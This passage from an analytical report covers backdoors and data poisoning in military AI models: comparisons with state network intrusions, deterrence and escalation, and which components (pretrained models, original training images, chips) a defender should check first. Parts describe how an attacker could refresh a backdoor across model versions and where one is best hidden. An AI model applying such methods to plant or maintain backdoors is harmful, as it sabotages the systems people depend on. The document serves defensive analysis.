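| What exposes it | Logins, stolen passwords and odd traffic | Failures that share a feature |
| What ends it | Someone finds the intruders and shuts them out | New data or a new base model, even if nobody suspects anything |
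| Public evidence | Confirmed intrusions | Laboratory experiments |

Volt Typhoon is good evidence that a state will spend years preparing to sabotage a rival, but weak evidence that it would choose a model backdoor. The group's return visits suggest it values being able to check its access.

An intruder inside a defence contractor's network could combine the two methods by copying each new version of a model, testing the trigger on it and replacing the backdoor if it had weakened. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Volt Typhoon has done this, but the risk is a reason to treat a break-in at a model developer as a possible poisoning case, even if the intruder seems only to have copied files.

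### What secrecy does to deterrence

A secret weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, but revealing it may not help either. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that if the owner proves the weapon exists, the other side can fix the weakness it exploits, and if the owner offers no proof, the other side may not believe the claim. In the 1960s, the United States kept quiet about its ability to track Soviet missile submarines so that the Soviets wouldn't counter it. When a spy ring revealed the ability, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of it.

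Green and Long found in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might struggle to respond. A defender who learns of a model backdoor can respond by switching to another model, so a backdoor is suited to carrying out attacks rather than threatening them.

An attacker that has planted a backdoor might still hint that it has compromised a rival's models without saying which. The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while misleading them about how. A vague hint could make the rival distrust its sound models, but it could also prompt the rival to replace the compromised one.

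Secrecy also weakens the victim's deterrence. A defender who hasn't found a backdoor can't threaten to punish whoever planted it, a problem Hershkovitz calls a "deterrence deficit". Detection alone may not solve this. The United States has identified Volt Typhoon and publicly blamed China, but *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concludes that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour.

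*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that the US lacks a clear posture for deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems, and calls this a significant gap. The paper recommends a short public statement of likely consequences, such as sanctions, backed by a more detailed and largely classified plan.

### Discovery and suspicion in a crisis

An undiscovered backdoor may be more dangerous to peace than a discovered one. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines secret attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Only the attacker knows that the balance of power has shifted, so the victim may refuse a compromise it would otherwise accept. A compromised vehicle detector would have a much smaller effect. The argument applies better if many of an army's reconnaissance and targeting models share the same backdoor, so that its leaders badly overrate their chances of winning.

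States are especially likely to discover an intrusion during a crisis, because they search harder then. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes how leaders might attack first because they fear the intrusion, or use it as another reason for a war they already favored. They might also decide that the threat is a bluff, or hold back despite taking it seriously. Studies have found little connection between cyber attacks and escalation, but they include no military crisis between great powers, so they provide little evidence about the most dangerous case.

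The victim of an ordinary network intrusion may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. A backdoor's purpose is likely to be clearer, because a detector that ignores vehicles with a certain marking has no obvious use for spying. But the victim may not know whether anyone planted the fault, since it could equally come from a natural trigger or careless labeling, and the data may have passed through several countries. Leaders would have a poor basis for retaliation, particularly if the evidence was a scanner's alarm.

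Suspicion of a backdoor can do damage even if none exists. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that fear of cyber interference could push a nuclear-armed state to use its weapons before it loses them, regardless of how well the interference would work. Conventional forces are more likely to make decisions more slowly. Hershkovitz expects leaders to overrule or abandon their AI tools, and Conti counts this loss of trust among the benefits of poisoning for the attacker. An army that has practised working without a suspect model is under less pressure to act rashly or fail to act.

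### Doctrine, known operations and speculation

Published US doctrine covers preparing for attacks in advance. In 2010 the Pentagon defined cyber "preparation of the environment" to include securing future access to an adversary's systems, networks or data. Conti also cites a special operations manual that covers clandestine access before a conflict, and a Pentagon intelligence manual that doesn't define specific cyber techniques. He presents data poisoning as an extension of this doctrine, but this is his own legal argument, not evidence that a poisoning programme exists.

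The confirmed operations, such as Crypto AG and Volt Typhoon, involved machines and networks. Evidence for some other secret programmes is weaker. CANOPY WING, an alleged American plan from the 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, is known from documents that East German intelligence obtained.

Dormant backdoors in military models remain speculative. *AI Integrity*, a report by the think tank IAPS, likens a model that secretly serves an attacker to a sleeper agent. Banerjee imagines a drone that works normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage. Laboratory results make such a drone plausible, but neither source identifies a real one.

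### What a defender should check first

A backdoor planted for a future war has to be in something that will still be in use when the war starts. The likely lifetimes for the example detector are as follows.

| Component | How long it stays in use | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| One week's finished model | About a week | Nobody outside the drone fleet |
| A batch of frontline images | As long as the developer keeps it in the training set | Allies and companies on a shared platform |
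| The original 20,000 images and labels | Probably years | The developer's other models |
| The pretrained model | Until the developer chooses another | Anyone who downloads it |
| The chip | Until the drone is lost or scrapped | Every buyer of that chip |

Replacing the model every week offers less protection than it seems to, because each version can relearn the backdoor if the developer trains it on the same tainted images. During a war, the weekly batch is easier to tamper with, but the original images deserve more attention when defending against a backdoor planted beforehand. They are also a better place to hide a backdoor if the attacker wants to avoid harming its own side, because few others besides the developer use them.

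Pretrained models are the most widely shared components that can carry a backdoor in their parameters. An army should find out how many of its systems are built on each one, and first check the models used in the most systems.

The developer can limit how long a backdoor lasts without finding it. If the developer restarted training from an unrelated pretrained model every year, no backdoor in a pretrained model would last more than a year. The developer would need to deal with the original images separately, for example by gradually replacing them with newly collected ones labeled by a different contractor.

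Testing should also include conditions the army expects only in war. During exercises, crews could fly the detector under jamming, over vehicles with wartime markings and camouflage, and alongside equipment that normally stays in storage. Intelligence staff could supply pictures of markings a rival's army has practised with but rarely shows in public.
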